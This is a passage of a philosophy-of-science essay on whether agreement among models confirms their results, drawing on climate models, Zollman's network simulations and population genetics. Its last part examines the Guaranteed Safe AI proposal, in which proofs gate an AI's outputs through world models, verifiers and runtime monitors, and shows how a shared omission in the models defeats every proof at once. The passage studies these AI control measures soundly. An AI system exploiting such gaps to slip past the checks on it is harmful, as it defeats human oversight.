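| Past warming | The core, and also the forecast if both results are robust |
| The relationship between the core and past warming | Nothing, although it supports past warming anyway |

The second row also applies to bad news, since evidence against an auxiliary that all the models keep counts against their shared results.

Lehtinen justifies the third row by arguing that if modellers can derive a result without a particular cloud formula, the result does not need that formula. He concludes that evidence for the formula gives the result no support, which is too strong. Suppose that the core is true and that one of three cloud formulas is correct. The first has a probability of 0.2, and the second and third have 0.4 each. Nobody has tried the third, which has an even chance of yielding the result. Satellite observations then raise the first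 formula's probability to 0.6 and lower the other two to 0.2 each.

If modellers have derived the result only with the first formula, the observations raise its probability from 0.6 to 0.8. If they have also derived it with the second, the observations raise it from 0.8 to 0.9. The second derivation halves the support that the observations give, but that support would disappear only if the result also held under the third formula. Lloyd was therefore right to count evidence for the auxiliary assumptions, including those that some models drop.

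### Runs without added greenhouse gases

All the models discussed so far contain the core, so they cannot show whether the result would occur without it. Climate scientists find out by running models with only natural influences, such as the sun and volcanoes. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* reports that these runs fail to reproduce the warming between 1860 and 2010.

The IPCC's 2021 report, which draws on both such runs and observations, estimated that people warmed the surface by 1.07 °C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. It estimated that the sun and volcanoes changed the surface temperature by no more than 0.1 °C in either direction over the same period, and that the climate's own fluctuations changed it by no more than 0.2 °C. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster et al., 2025) estimated that the surface was 1.24 °C warmer in 2015–2024 than in 1850–1900,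 and attributed 1.22 °C of this to people.

These runs strengthen the second link in a way that another agreeing model could not, because the warming disappears when modellers remove the core. Lehtinen points out that a failure of robustness helps here. If the warming had remained, it would not have depended on the core, and the temperature records would have given the core no support.

The models might still all understate some natural cause, such as changes in the sun. Scientists need other observations to rule this out. For example, a brighter sun should warm both the surface and the upper atmosphere, whereas an increase in greenhouse gases should warm the surface but cool the upper atmosphere. Measurements show that the upper atmosphere has cooled.

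### When another derivation lowers support

The same reasoning implies that a new derivation can make a forecast less credible. Suppose that modellers have derived past warming from several models that contain the core, and then someone derives it from the auxiliaries alone. The record of past warming now supports the core much less, if at all, and so supports the forecast less. In the earlier calculation, if the probability that the core produces past warming fell from 0.9 to 0.2, the probability of the forecast would fall from 0.72 to 0.63, even though nobody had made a new observation and past warming had become more robust.

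A derivation can also link a forecast to a result that observations contradict. Lehtinen imagines that in 2007 modellers had found another model that shared the core but not the suspect components, and still yielded both the forecast and the slow melting of the ice. This would have suggested that the core was responsible for the slow melting, so the ice observations would have counted against the forecast. Modellers therefore can't say how much a new derivation supports a forecast without knowing what else the models yield and how those results compare with observation.

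Lehtinen thinks measurements are different because further agreement among them never lowers support. He is right that support from a measurement doesn't have to pass through a chain of derivations. But agreement among measurements can lower support in another way. In the earlier example of three tests with a shared part, a third positive result made it more likely that the part had failed.

### Casini and Landes's calculation

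Lehtinen's rules do not give the size of the gain. Casini and Landes (2022), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, use ordinary Bayesian probability to work out when agreement confirms a hypothesis. In their example from finance, extreme price changes are more common than a bell curve predicts, and large changes tend to follow one another. Two models reproduce these patterns. One treats traders like particles in a fluid that switch between states, and the other gives them trading rules that evolve by natural selection. In both, traders differ from one another, whereas standard theory assumes they are all equally rational. The hypothesis is that the patterns require these differences.

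Casini and Landes assign a probability that each model's auxiliary assumptions are similar to reality, and argue that a model with differing traders is somewhat more likely to match real prices if the hypothesis is true. Each success then multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by a factor above one, which is 1.2 in one of their illustrations. With that factor, ten independent successful models would raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.61, and twenty would raise it to 0.91. A model designed specifically to match the data would add almost nothing, and a model of equally rational traders that matched the data would count against the hypothesis.

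The result depends on the factor being above one, and Casini and Landes accept that the advantage behind it could be small. A model with differing traders shows at most that differences among traders can produce the patterns. To learn whether those differences are necessary, economists need models without them, just as climate scientists need runs without added greenhouse gases. Casini and Landes count it as support when models without the differences fail to produce the patterns.

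Casini and Landes extend to models a finding about experiments, that repeating a test can sometimes provide more confirmation than varying it when the auxiliary assumptions depend on one another. Lehtinen rejects this extension because repeating a derivation, unlike repeating an experiment, brings no new data. Rerunning a simulation that uses random numbers may give a different result, but it still shows only what the model implies and cannot reveal whether a shared auxiliary assumption is responsible.

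### Components with zero probability

Brian McLoone (2025), in *How to think about Indirect Confirmation*, raises a more basic objection. Suppose modellers have dropped every auxiliary except one false assumption about clouds, which all the models share. The temperature records would then have to support the core and that assumption together. But modellers know the assumption is false, so the combination has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. McLoone concludes that the records can't support a forecast through such a combination.

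Lehtinen replies that by this standard no model could gain support, since all models contain idealizations. He adds that modellers may have good reason to think the false assumption makes no difference, even before they derive the results without it. They can then take the records to support the forecast, while allowing a small chance that the assumption is responsible for both results.

McLoone is right about the combination, and Lehtinen should not say that observations confirm it. But Lehtinen's second reply suggests a better way to describe the chain, in which support does not have to pass through anything with a probability of zero. In the earlier calculation, support passed through the core alone, which had a probability of 0.5. The false assumption mattered only because it made the second and third links less certain.

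This works only if the core could be true. If modellers know that the core is an idealization too, they have to replace it with a weaker claim, for instance that the strength with which greenhouse gases absorb heat lies within a certain range, and check that the results follow from that. They also need grounds for thinking that the remaining false assumption is harmless, and agreement among models that all contain it can't provide them.

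### Parker's conditions for agreement on a forecast

In *When Climate Models Agree*, Wendy Parker sets out what scientists would have to show to draw conclusions from agreement on a forecast. To conclude that the forecast is likely to be true, they would have to show that at least one of the models is likely to be right about it. To justify a significant increase in confidence, they would have to show that the agreement is much more probable if the forecast is true than if it is false. Parker also considers whether agreement could increase the security of a claim to have evidence, so that the claim would still hold if one of the assumptions behind it failed.

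The first condition is very close to Orzack and Sober's first case, in which a modeller knows that at least one of her models is true. Parker requires only that at least one model is likely to be right about the forecast, not that one is known to be true in every detail. The argument by cases is otherwise the same, and scientists still need grounds for its premise other than the agreement itself. The track record of earlier collections of models might provide those grounds, or the way the scientists put the collection together. Neither was good enough in 2011, because scientists had no long record of forecasts decades ahead and had gathered whatever models research centres had available instead of designing a set to cover the uncertainties. The second condition was also in doubt, because models with shared errors may agree on a false forecast.

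Parker's conclusion is compatible with Lehtinen's. She denies that agreement justified a significant increase in confidence, while he claims only that it can justify some increase given suitable evidence. Winsberg draws a similar contrast between Parker, who asks what agreement itself adds, and Lloyd, who assesses the models' evidence as a whole.

### The models that ran too hot

Scientists preparing the IPCC's 2021 report had to decide how much weight to give a cluster of models. Zelinka and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, compared 27 of the newest models. The models' climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, and ten of them gave more than 4.5 °C. The values were higher mainly because low clouds outside the tropics thinned more in the new models as the planet warmed, and so reflected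 less sunlight.

The agreement of ten models from different research centres is weaker evidence for a high climate sensitivity than it might seem, because many of the most sensitive models overstated the warming since about 1980. One of them, with a sensitivity above 5 °C, simulated the Earth of about 50 million years ago as much hotter than geological evidence indicates. The IPCC drew on the temperature record, ancient climates and studies of individual processes such as clouds, and concluded that the sensitivity was probably between 2.5 and 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. It also used this evidence to adjust its temperature projections instead of simply averaging the models. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and four other climate scientists warned in *Nature* that researchers who still took a simple average would overstate future warming.

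The observations counted against the ten models' forecasts in the same indirect way that observations can support a forecast. How the models represented clouds affected both the warming they simulated for recent decades and the warming they predicted, so an error in the simulated warming was a reason to distrust the predictions. The less specific forecast, that more greenhouse gases will cause further warming, was unaffected because the least sensitive models also predict it.

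## Using agreement and disagreement to explore models and find errors

The climate models that ran too hot were still useful, because comparing them with earlier models showed scientists that they needed to observe low clouds more closely. Scientists could learn this without trusting any model's forecast. Several philosophers think this kind of exploration is the main use of robustness analysis.

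Odenbaugh and Alexandrova deny that agreement among models confirms anything, but they recommend robustness analysis as a way to discover causal hypotheses, which others can then test. Levins described the search for robust theorems as a way to find out "how much we can get away with not knowing" while still understanding a system. For example, an ecologist who learns that a pesticide's effect doesn't depend on crowding among prey doesn't need to spend a season measuring that crowding.

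### Narrowing the list before testing

Patrick Forber's *Confirmation and Explaining How Possible* (2010) says that biologists use models before they test a hypothesis, to help decide which explanations are possible and therefore count as rivals to test it against. Suppose a biologist finds that every member of a species carries a gene variant that reduces fitness by 1 per cent per copy. The variant might have spread by chance. According to population genetics, a new variant of this kind has about a 1 in 60 chance of taking over a population of 20, but less than one in a billion billion in a population of 1,000. If she has evidence that the species was never rare, she can drop chance as a rival explanation. She still needs observations to choose among the explanations that remain.

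Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, makes the stronger claim that robustness analysis can provide "if not confirmation, then something near enough." Her main example is Motoo Kimura's 1968 argument about neutral mutations, which neither help nor harm the organism. A population of *N* individuals has 2*N* copies of each gene. If neutral mutations arise at rate *u* per copy, each generation has 2*Nu* new ones, and each has a 1/(2*N*) chance of eventually replacing all the other copies. Neutral mutations therefore replace older variants at rate *u*, whatever the size of the population.

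If mutations in a gene are perfectly neutral and each site changes independently of the others, changes that alter the protein and those that don't should occur in the same ratio within a species as between species. These assumptions are almost never strictly true, but biologists use the prediction as a baseline. In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman compared one gene in closely related fruit flies. They found 7 changes that altered the protein to 17 that didn't between species, but only 2 to 42 within them, and concluded that natural selection had favoured some of the changes to the protein.

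The example shows that a false model can be essential to a test. It gives less support to robustness analysis, because it involved no agreement among models. Kimura's argument uses a single model, and the evidence for selection came from the flies' DNA.

### Finding the smallest difference

To look for an error, a modeller can list her models in a table with a column for each assumption and one for the result. She then picks out two models that differ as little as possible, one of which yields the result while the other does not. Finally, she checks in the target the assumption on which they differ. For the pesticide, the table might look like this, where *c* is again the harm that predators do one another:

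| Prey crowd one another | Predators become full | *c* | Pesticide increases prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.05 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.2 | No |

The last two models differ only in *c*, so the ecologist should measure how much predators harm one another. If she had only the third and fifth models, any of three assumptions could explain why they disagree. She could then build intermediate models, changing one assumption at a time, until the result disappeared. When two models differ in many assumptions, it is quicker to start halfway. If they differ in 16, she can put the changes in order and make the first eight. If the result still holds, one of the later changes removes it, and if not, one of the first eight does. By halving the remaining changes each time, she can find a single change that removes the result with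 four models. This works only if the intermediate models can be solved, and the change she finds may matter only in combination with the others she has made.

If two models of the same orchard give opposite answers, the modeller knows that at least one is wrong about the orchard, even if she doesn't know whether either is true. Another agreement couldn't show her this, since models that agree may both be wrong. She also learns that the difference between the models is enough to change the answer, given everything they share. She doesn't learn which model is wrong, and an assumption they share may also be false. If the models describe different orchards, their answers don't contradict each other. Both may be right, and she has found a boundary between the places where the result holds and those where it doesn't.

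Houkes and colleagues suggest that the main purpose of rebuilding a model in a different framework may be to find negative results, because a failure to reproduce the original result can reveal assumptions that everyone had overlooked.

### Zollman's sparse networks

A debate about how scientists should share their results shows how much we can learn from a restriction. Kevin Zollman argued in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that a community is sometimes more likely to reach the truth if its members know less about one another's experiments.

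He begins with four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with a familiar one. They give probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to the new treatment's being better, and each uses the treatment she thinks best, so only the last two try the new one. Suppose it really is better, but both get a disappointing result, which had a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. After all four see both results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so they can't discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have kept using the new treatment.

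The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this over many rounds. The old treatment succeeds half the time and the new one with probability 0.501, but the researchers know only that the new one's probability is either 0.501 or 0.499. Each starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better. In every round she gives 1,000 patients the treatment she prefers, then updates by Bayes' theorem on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. A run ends when everyone has abandoned the new treatment or everyone is almost certain that it is better.

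Zollman compared a cycle, in which each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, with a complete network, in which each sees everyone's results. With ten researchers, those in the cycle find the better treatment in about 97 per cent of runs, compared with about 89 per cent in the complete network, but they take much longer. He then tried every possible network of up to six researchers and found the same pattern. Unlucky results in a sparse network reach only a few people, so someone usually keeps trying the new treatment long enough to correct the error.

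Zollman wrote in a footnote that changing the difference between the treatments affected the networks' speed and reliability but never how the networks ranked. Ten years later, three philosophers examined this robustness claim.

### The range in which the effect holds

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) reran the model with different success rates for the new treatment (0.501 to 0.7), numbers of researchers (4 to 100) and numbers of patients per round, running each setting at least 10,000 times. The third column below gives the chance, calculated from the binomial distribution, that the better treatment looks worse in a batch of 1,000 patients.

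| New treatment's success rate | Researchers | Chance of a misleading batch | Cycle's advantage in reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 10 | 46% | about 8 points |
| 0.51 | 10 | 25% | under 2 points |
| 0.525 | 10 | 5% | none found |
| 0.501 | 100 | 46% | 0.9 points |

The first three rows differ only in the success rate, and the first and last differ only in the number of researchers, so the table isolates the effect of each. The cycle's advantage shrinks when the treatments are easier to tell apart and when many researchers are collecting data. It also shrinks when each researcher treats more patients per round. In the largest community, with 100 researchers, the cycle was much slower, taking 1,977 rounds on average to settle the question, compared with 20 for the complete network.

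Rosenstock and colleagues never found more connected groups of scientists outperforming less connected ones, and they allow that less connected groups may keep an advantage too small for their simulations to detect. Zollman's footnote may therefore be literally true, but an advantage too small to detect in 10,000 runs is no reason to limit communication among scientists.

They also learned about the mechanism from a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. The cycle outperforms the complete network when researchers do this 5 per cent of the time, but the complete network does better at 35 per cent. Because the two versions of the model differ only in this rate, their disagreement suggests that the cycle helps by keeping someone working on the unpopular option, and that it loses its advantage when researchers try that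 option anyway. In this model too, the difference between the networks shrank as the better option became more obvious.

Rosenstock and colleagues therefore recommend other remedies for hard problems, such as having researchers keep investigating both theories or requiring more data before drawing a conclusion. These remedies protect a community from giving up too early without hiding data from anyone.

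The restriction also shows what to look for in a real field. By the usual standards of a clinical trial (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), distinguishing a success rate of 50.1 per cent from a known rate of 50 per cent takes about two million patients, while distinguishing 52.5 per cent from 50 takes about 3,100. Someone who wants to apply Zollman's result to a branch of medicine can check which of these cases its problems resemble, whether its researchers drop treatments that look worse, and how many researchers it has.

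It is less clear how far the finding should lower confidence in the original effect. In the abstract of a preprint, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called less communication "a robustly poor recommendation". That is too strong, since in the first row of the table less communication prevents about seven in ten failures. The published article says only that confidence should fall to some degree, because nobody knows which settings describe real communities. This is reasonable for someone who had expected the effect everywhere, but someone who already knew that her field faced very hard problems would have less reason to change her mind.

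### Later models and experiments

Several models of a different kind, in which researchers search a landscape of possible solutions for the highest point, reproduced Zollman's result. But Houkes and colleagues report that AnneMarie Borg and three co-authors failed to reproduce it in a model in which scientists exchange arguments. Borg's group traced the failure to assumptions that the earlier models lacked. Whether communication helps in their model depends partly on whether scientists pass on arguments against their own position. In another model, from *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026), denser networks can help or hurt even perfectly Bayesian learners, depending on what information the learners receive. Dunja Šešelja uses this debate to argue that a highly idealized simulation explains more when modellers examine it as one of a class.

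Zollman (2025) accepts the restriction in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, where he says that the value of diverse behaviour "depends critically on the difficulty of the problem" and cites Rosenstock and colleagues. He adds that experiments with people, including one by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, are consistent with a benefit from limiting information. However, *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports that Mason and Watts found the opposite: groups with shorter paths between members earned more, even on complex problems. It also reports later work by Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic in which the better network depends on how people learn from one another. The experiments therefore don't yet settle whether difficulty is the condition that matters outside the models.

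### Pseudo-robustness

Zollman's footnote illustrates a mild form of what William Wimsatt called pseudo-robustness, or "illusory robustness". Wimsatt warned that a result can appear to hold across independent models when people have assumed on weak evidence that the models are independent. Zollman's three networks differed in shape, but all three had few researchers working on a very hard problem.

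Wimsatt's own example is more serious. It concerns models that agreed that selection between groups of organisms has almost no effect. In the late 1970s the biologist Michael Wade reviewed these models and found that they shared assumptions unfavourable to group selection. One was that migrants from all groups mix in a common pool before founding new groups. Suppose half the groups have 80 per cent cooperators and the other half have 20 per cent. If each new group has 25 founders drawn at random from the common pool, most new groups will have between 40 and 60 per cent cooperators, leaving little difference between groups for selection to act on. If all the founders of each new group come from the same old group, most of the difference survives.

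Wade also bred flour beetles in the laboratory, selecting whole populations for high or low numbers, and produced large differences between them within a few generations. Another model from the common pool would have agreed with the rest. Wade found the error by comparing the models' assumptions with one another and their shared result with an experiment.

### Whether narrowing is already confirmation

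A defender of confirmation might reply that these supposedly modest uses already confirm something. Suppose the biologist studying the harmful variant can explain its spread only by chance, a hidden benefit, or a link to a useful gene. If she rules out chance, both of the other explanations become more probable.

The reply is correct, but the gain depends on two observations, that the variant is everywhere and that the species was never rare. Both surviving explanations also share the gain, although at most one of them is true. Exploring models can also add possible explanations as well as eliminate them. Suppose someone gives strong prejudice a probability of 0.6 as the cause of a city's segregation, then sees Schelling's checkerboard model and gives mild preferences 0.2. If she reduces the probabilities of her other explanations proportionally, strong prejudice falls to 0.48.

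Sober made the opposite objection to Plutynski, that deriving results like Kimura's is part of discovering hypotheses, not of justifying them. Plutynski answered that the two are hard to separate, because such a derivation can determine what counts as an adequate test. She is right about that, since McDonald and Kreitman could not have interpreted their counts without the neutral theory. But if the two ratios had been equal, they would have used the same derivation and found no sign of selection.

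## Judging a safety property proved in several world models

A proof that a robot will never run into anyone is derived from a model of the robot and its surroundings. Engineers who prove this in three models have the kind of agreement that Orzack and Sober distrusted, and people could get hurt if the engineers trust it too much. The problem has become practical because some AI researchers want developers to provide such proofs before deploying powerful systems.

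### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can find dangerous behaviour in an AI system but can't show that there is none. They want developers of high-risk systems to provide a quantitative guarantee, which has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
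- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system can remain a black box. Steve Omohundro, one of the co-authors, explains how in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The system has to submit each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification, and a simple "gatekeeper" program checks the proof before the solution can affect anything.

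Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A trained black-box simulator ranks low, a causal model fully audited by human experts ranks higher, and a model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics ranks higher still. They expect engineers to mix these, for example by modelling a machine's sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

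Their definition also allows a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them. Engineers can require a proof in every model in the set, or use the distribution to average the chance of harm across models. If three models have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chance of harm is zero in the first two and at most 0.01 in the third, the overall chance of harm is at most 0.002. But this figure accounts only for possibilities that at least one of the models includes, so Dalrymple and colleagues also want world models to represent Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can assign a probability.

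The British research agency ARIA has put £59m into a programme based on these ideas, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple launched the programme to show that AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. By November 2025 he had stopped its machine-learning strand. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann has since become programme director. Her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18m intended for machine learning to an open-source toolkit for modelling and proof, and says the programme will close at the end of 2027. ARIA has also dropped a planned call for applications that control physical systems, and is spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects.

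ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to doubts about world models. Its theory teams are still developing languages in which to "soundly over approximate" many kinds of system, as ARIA's *Funded projects* puts it. But the next demonstrations will be mainly in software, where a world model can be much simpler. For instance, when an AI system translates a program from one programming language to another, the world model may need to specify only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

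### A robot that stops for people

Dalrymple and colleagues also give the harder example of a household robot that must move safely around people. Suppose engineers want a delivery robot in an office to keep half a metre away from everyone. No robot can stop a person from walking up to it, so the engineers specify that the robot must never move while anyone is within half a metre.

The robot travels at 1 metre per second and begins to stop when it detects someone 3 metres away. It takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at *b* metres per second squared. If the person walks straight towards it at *w* metres per second, the gap in metres when the robot comes to rest is

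3 − 0.3 − 1/(2*b*) − *w*(0.3 + 1/*b*).

The terms after the 3 are the distance the robot covers before it brakes, the distance it covers while braking, and the distance the person covers in the meantime. The engineers build three models, in all of which people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second:

| Model | How people walk | Braking (m/s²) | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | At a steady speed in a straight line | 2 | 1.25 m |
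| Turning | Changing speed and direction at any moment | 2 | 1.25 m |
| Wet-floor | At a steady speed in a straight line | 1.5 | 0.92 m |

The specification holds in all three models. But in all three, the robot sees people as soon as they come within 3 metres, whereas the office has doorways that can hide people until they are closer. If someone steps out of a doorway 1 metre ahead and walks towards the robot, they collide about 0.4 seconds later, while the robot is still moving at about 0.8 metres per second. The engineers could easily miss this assumption, because the equations contain no term for visibility.

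### What a proof needs in order to transfer

All three models are false, but not every false assumption threatens the proof. In the turning model, people can reverse direction instantly, which no real person can do. This is harmless because the model includes every path a real person could take at those speeds, as well as many impossible ones, and the robot stops in time for all of them. The assumption about visibility is dangerous because it excludes something that happens in real offices.

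A proof therefore transfers to the real system if the model leaves out nothing that bears on the property, however much it adds. Such a model is a sound abstraction. Leaving probabilities aside, Dalrymple and colleagues' definition compares two procedures. In the first, we start with a real state of the office, let a moment pass, and describe the outcome in the model's terms. In the second, we describe the same starting state in the model's terms and run the model for one step. The model is sound if the first procedure's outcome is always among those the second allows.

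If this holds for every step, it holds for any number of steps, so each real sequence of events has a counterpart in the model. Suppose that in all of the model's sequences, the robot never moves while within half a metre of a person. Then the robot in the office never does so either, provided the model's description is detailed enough to record whether someone is that close.

Ammann concedes that the guarantees are about a model and that no model represents the world perfectly, but argues that a model has to be accurate, not exact. For example, a model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model includes a set of actions a person might take, and the verifier checks that the specification holds for all of them, so nobody has to predict which one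 the person will choose.

Critics doubt that engineers can build such models for the systems that matter most. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that we are very unlikely to have models and initial data accurate enough for strong guarantees in the physical world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that one type of proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that nobody needs to model the human body to make a DNA synthesizer safer. A biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and engineers would then have to prove only that the machine makes nothing else. This makes the world model far simpler, but the board becomes responsible for whether the listed sequences are harmless, because the proof no longer covers that.

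In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds also called the claim that useful sound models are feasible "risible". The robot example shows why such models are difficult to build. To be sure of covering everyone, the engineers could allow for people who sprint at 8 metres per second. On a wet floor the robot would then have to begin stopping when someone was 8.9 metres away, so it could hardly ever move in a busy office. If the model also lets people appear at any distance without warning, it is certainly sound in this respect, but no moving robot can meet the specification. The engineers need a model that allows everything people really do and still leaves the robot able to work. They may manage this in a warehouse with fences and marked walkways. As another commenter pointed out, it is much harder to see how anyone could do it for a chatbot that must not exploit its users' psychology.

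Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The walking speed is explicit in the model, so anyone can read and question it, but the engineers never wrote down an assumption about the doorways.

### The three cases restated

Orzack and Sober asked whether a modeller knows that at least one of her models is true. For a safety property, we can ask instead whether she knows that at least one is sound for that property.

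If the engineers know that at least one of their three models is sound, they can conclude that the robot meets its specification in the office. They don't have to know which model is sound, because they have a proof in each, and the proof in the sound one transfers to the office. This is a valid argument by cases, as it was for true models.

If the engineers know that none of the models is sound, the proofs alone guarantee nothing about the office. But engineers can know that a model is false without knowing that it is unsound. A set of idealized models could never satisfy Orzack and Sober's condition, but it can contain a sound model. For instance, the turning model would be sound in an office with a dry floor, clear views and nobody in a hurry.

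Soundness also avoids the circularity that threatened the weaker standard of adequacy. Whether a model is sound depends on what it leaves out, and the engineers can investigate that before they run the verifier, by watching how people move around the office.

The engineers may not need a single sound model, because the three proofs together cover every sequence of events that any of the models allows. If the floor is dry on some days and wet on others, neither a dry-floor model nor a wet-floor model is sound for the whole year, but together they may cover every day. The engineers still have to look for combinations of conditions that no model includes, such as a wet floor with people who turn. The formula covers that combination, since the worst anyone can do is walk straight at the robot at full speed.

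In practice, engineers seldom know that one of their models is sound. Suppose each of the three has a 0.6 chance of being sound. The probability that at least one is sound depends on how their failures are related:

| How the models fail | Probability that at least one is sound |
|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 0.936 |
| All together with probability 0.3, because of a shared omission, and otherwise independently | 0.698 |
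| Always together | 0.6 |

The first figure is 1 − 0.4³. The second assumes a 0.7 chance that the models have no shared omission. To keep its overall chance of being sound at 0.6, each model must have a 0.6/0.7 chance, or about 0.857, when there is no shared omission. The models then fail independently, and all three fail about 0.3 per cent of the time, so the overall probability that at least one is sound is 0.7 × 0.997. If all failures are shared, proving the property in three models instead of one does not raise the probability that at least one is sound.

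These are minimum probabilities for the property itself, because the robot might keep its distance even if no model is sound. But engineers who wrongly assume independence will estimate a 6.4 per cent chance that none of their proofs transfers, when the chance is about 30 per cent. A fourth model would raise the middle figure only from 0.698 to just under 0.7, and even a thousand more, written and checked by AI agents, could not raise it above 0.7.

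Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about redundant sensors, whose failure rates engineers can multiply only if the failures are independent. They also mention a real omission that let attackers break into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof about a program normally assumes that the computer's memory keeps whatever the program stores there. If an attacker can physically change the memory, all the proofs that share this assumption can fail at once.

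### What the replies offer the engineers

Weisberg's reply gives the engineers a conditional guarantee. If people come into view in time and walk no faster than 1.5 metres per second, and the robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared or more, it will never be moving within half a metre of anyone. For the quantities in the formula, the engineers can replace the "other things equal" clause with exact limits. On a wet floor, "in time" means at least 2.6 metres away. A buyer can check these conditions in her own building. But the engineers can only state the conditions they have thought of, and they might not have thought of the one about visibility. Low-level confirmation supports part of the guarantee, since physicists have long used the equations of motion to predict how machines brake, but it gives no comparable support to the assumptions about office workers.

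The replacement test shortens the list of conditions. The turning model shows that the result doesn't depend on people walking in straight lines. The wet-floor model also covers all stronger brakes, because the gap in the formula always grows as braking improves. The engineers have shown that the result doesn't depend on either assumption over a whole range of cases, which ecologists and economists can rarely do. They haven't tested the assumption about visibility, because they kept it in every model.

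On Schupbach's account, the proof in the turning model eliminates a rival explanation of the first proof, that the robot is safe only around people who walk straight. Another rival explanation is a fault in the verifier. The engineers can largely eliminate it by checking each proof with a separate program, which Dalrymple and colleagues say needs only a few hundred lines of code. The proofs can't eliminate the explanation that the robot is safe only around people it can see, because all three would have succeeded even if that were true.

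Indirect confirmation adds evidence from trials. Suppose the robot stops for 500 people in an open hall and leaves the gap the models predict each time. This supports the models' shared assumptions about reacting and braking, which makes the property more credible. It doesn't support the assumption about visibility, because nobody in an open hall steps out of a doorway.

A safety property also needs stronger evidence than a forecast does. A model that is right about 999 encounters in 1,000 is an excellent guide to how people usually behave, but it isn't sound, because soundness allows no relevant exceptions. If the robot meets 100 people a day, an exception will occur about every ten days.

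Those who use models to search for faults would tell the engineers to try to make the proof fail. When a verifier can't prove a property, it can often produce a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates the property. Suppose an engineer adds a fourth model in which people can appear anywhere. The verifier might return a sequence in which someone appears 1 metre in front of the robot, and the engineer can then check the office for places where this could happen. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann calls for tools that show human auditors counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She argues that as AI automates the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully.

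### Checking that the office stays within the models

The engineers can look for the doorways before an accident happens by recording how far away people are when they first come into view along the robot's routes. Suppose such a survey would reveal a shared omission 90 per cent of the time if there were one, and would never raise a false alarm. If it found nothing, the probability of a shared omission would fall from 0.3 to about 0.04, and the probability that at least one model is sound would rise from 0.698 to about 0.96. No number of further proofs could change the probabilities this much. In this office the survey would probably reveal the doorways, and the engineers could add them to the models and change the robot's routes or speed until the proof succeeded again.

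However, a survey can miss rare encounters. If the engineers record 1,000 encounters and everyone comes into view at least 3 metres away, they can be 95 per cent confident that people appear closer than that in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of encounters. At 100 encounters a day, that could still mean one every three or four days. People may also change their behaviour after the survey. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, which would undermine earlier safety tests. Office workers might similarly stop looking before they step into the corridor.

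For these reasons, Dalrymple and colleagues want an autonomous car to check continually whether the assumptions of its world model still hold, and to switch to a backup system if they don't. In all three of the robot's models, people come into view before they are closer than 3 metres. If the robot first detects someone at 2 metres, that contradicts all three models, even if the person is walking away and in no danger. The engineers can therefore discover the omission from harmless encounters, if they record them and treat them as failures of the models.

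Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The proof holds only while the office stays within the models, so it makes sense for the robot to check that it does. Monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were unconditional. But the name "guaranteed safe" then overstates what the proof alone can deliver. Another commenter on Ammann's post, who works on the approach, called the name a misnomer if the approach provides just one layer of protection among several.

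The backup system also needs a world model, but it can rely on weaker assumptions. If the robot slows to 0.3 metres per second after an alarm, it meets the specification on a wet floor as long as people come into view at least 1.4 metres away, instead of 2.6. Someone stepping out of a doorway 1 metre away would still be too close, so the robot must also keep away from doorways or stop. A monitor that relies on the robot's own sensors can't raise an alarm about a person those sensors never detect. A ceiling camera could, because it would show people the robot had missed.

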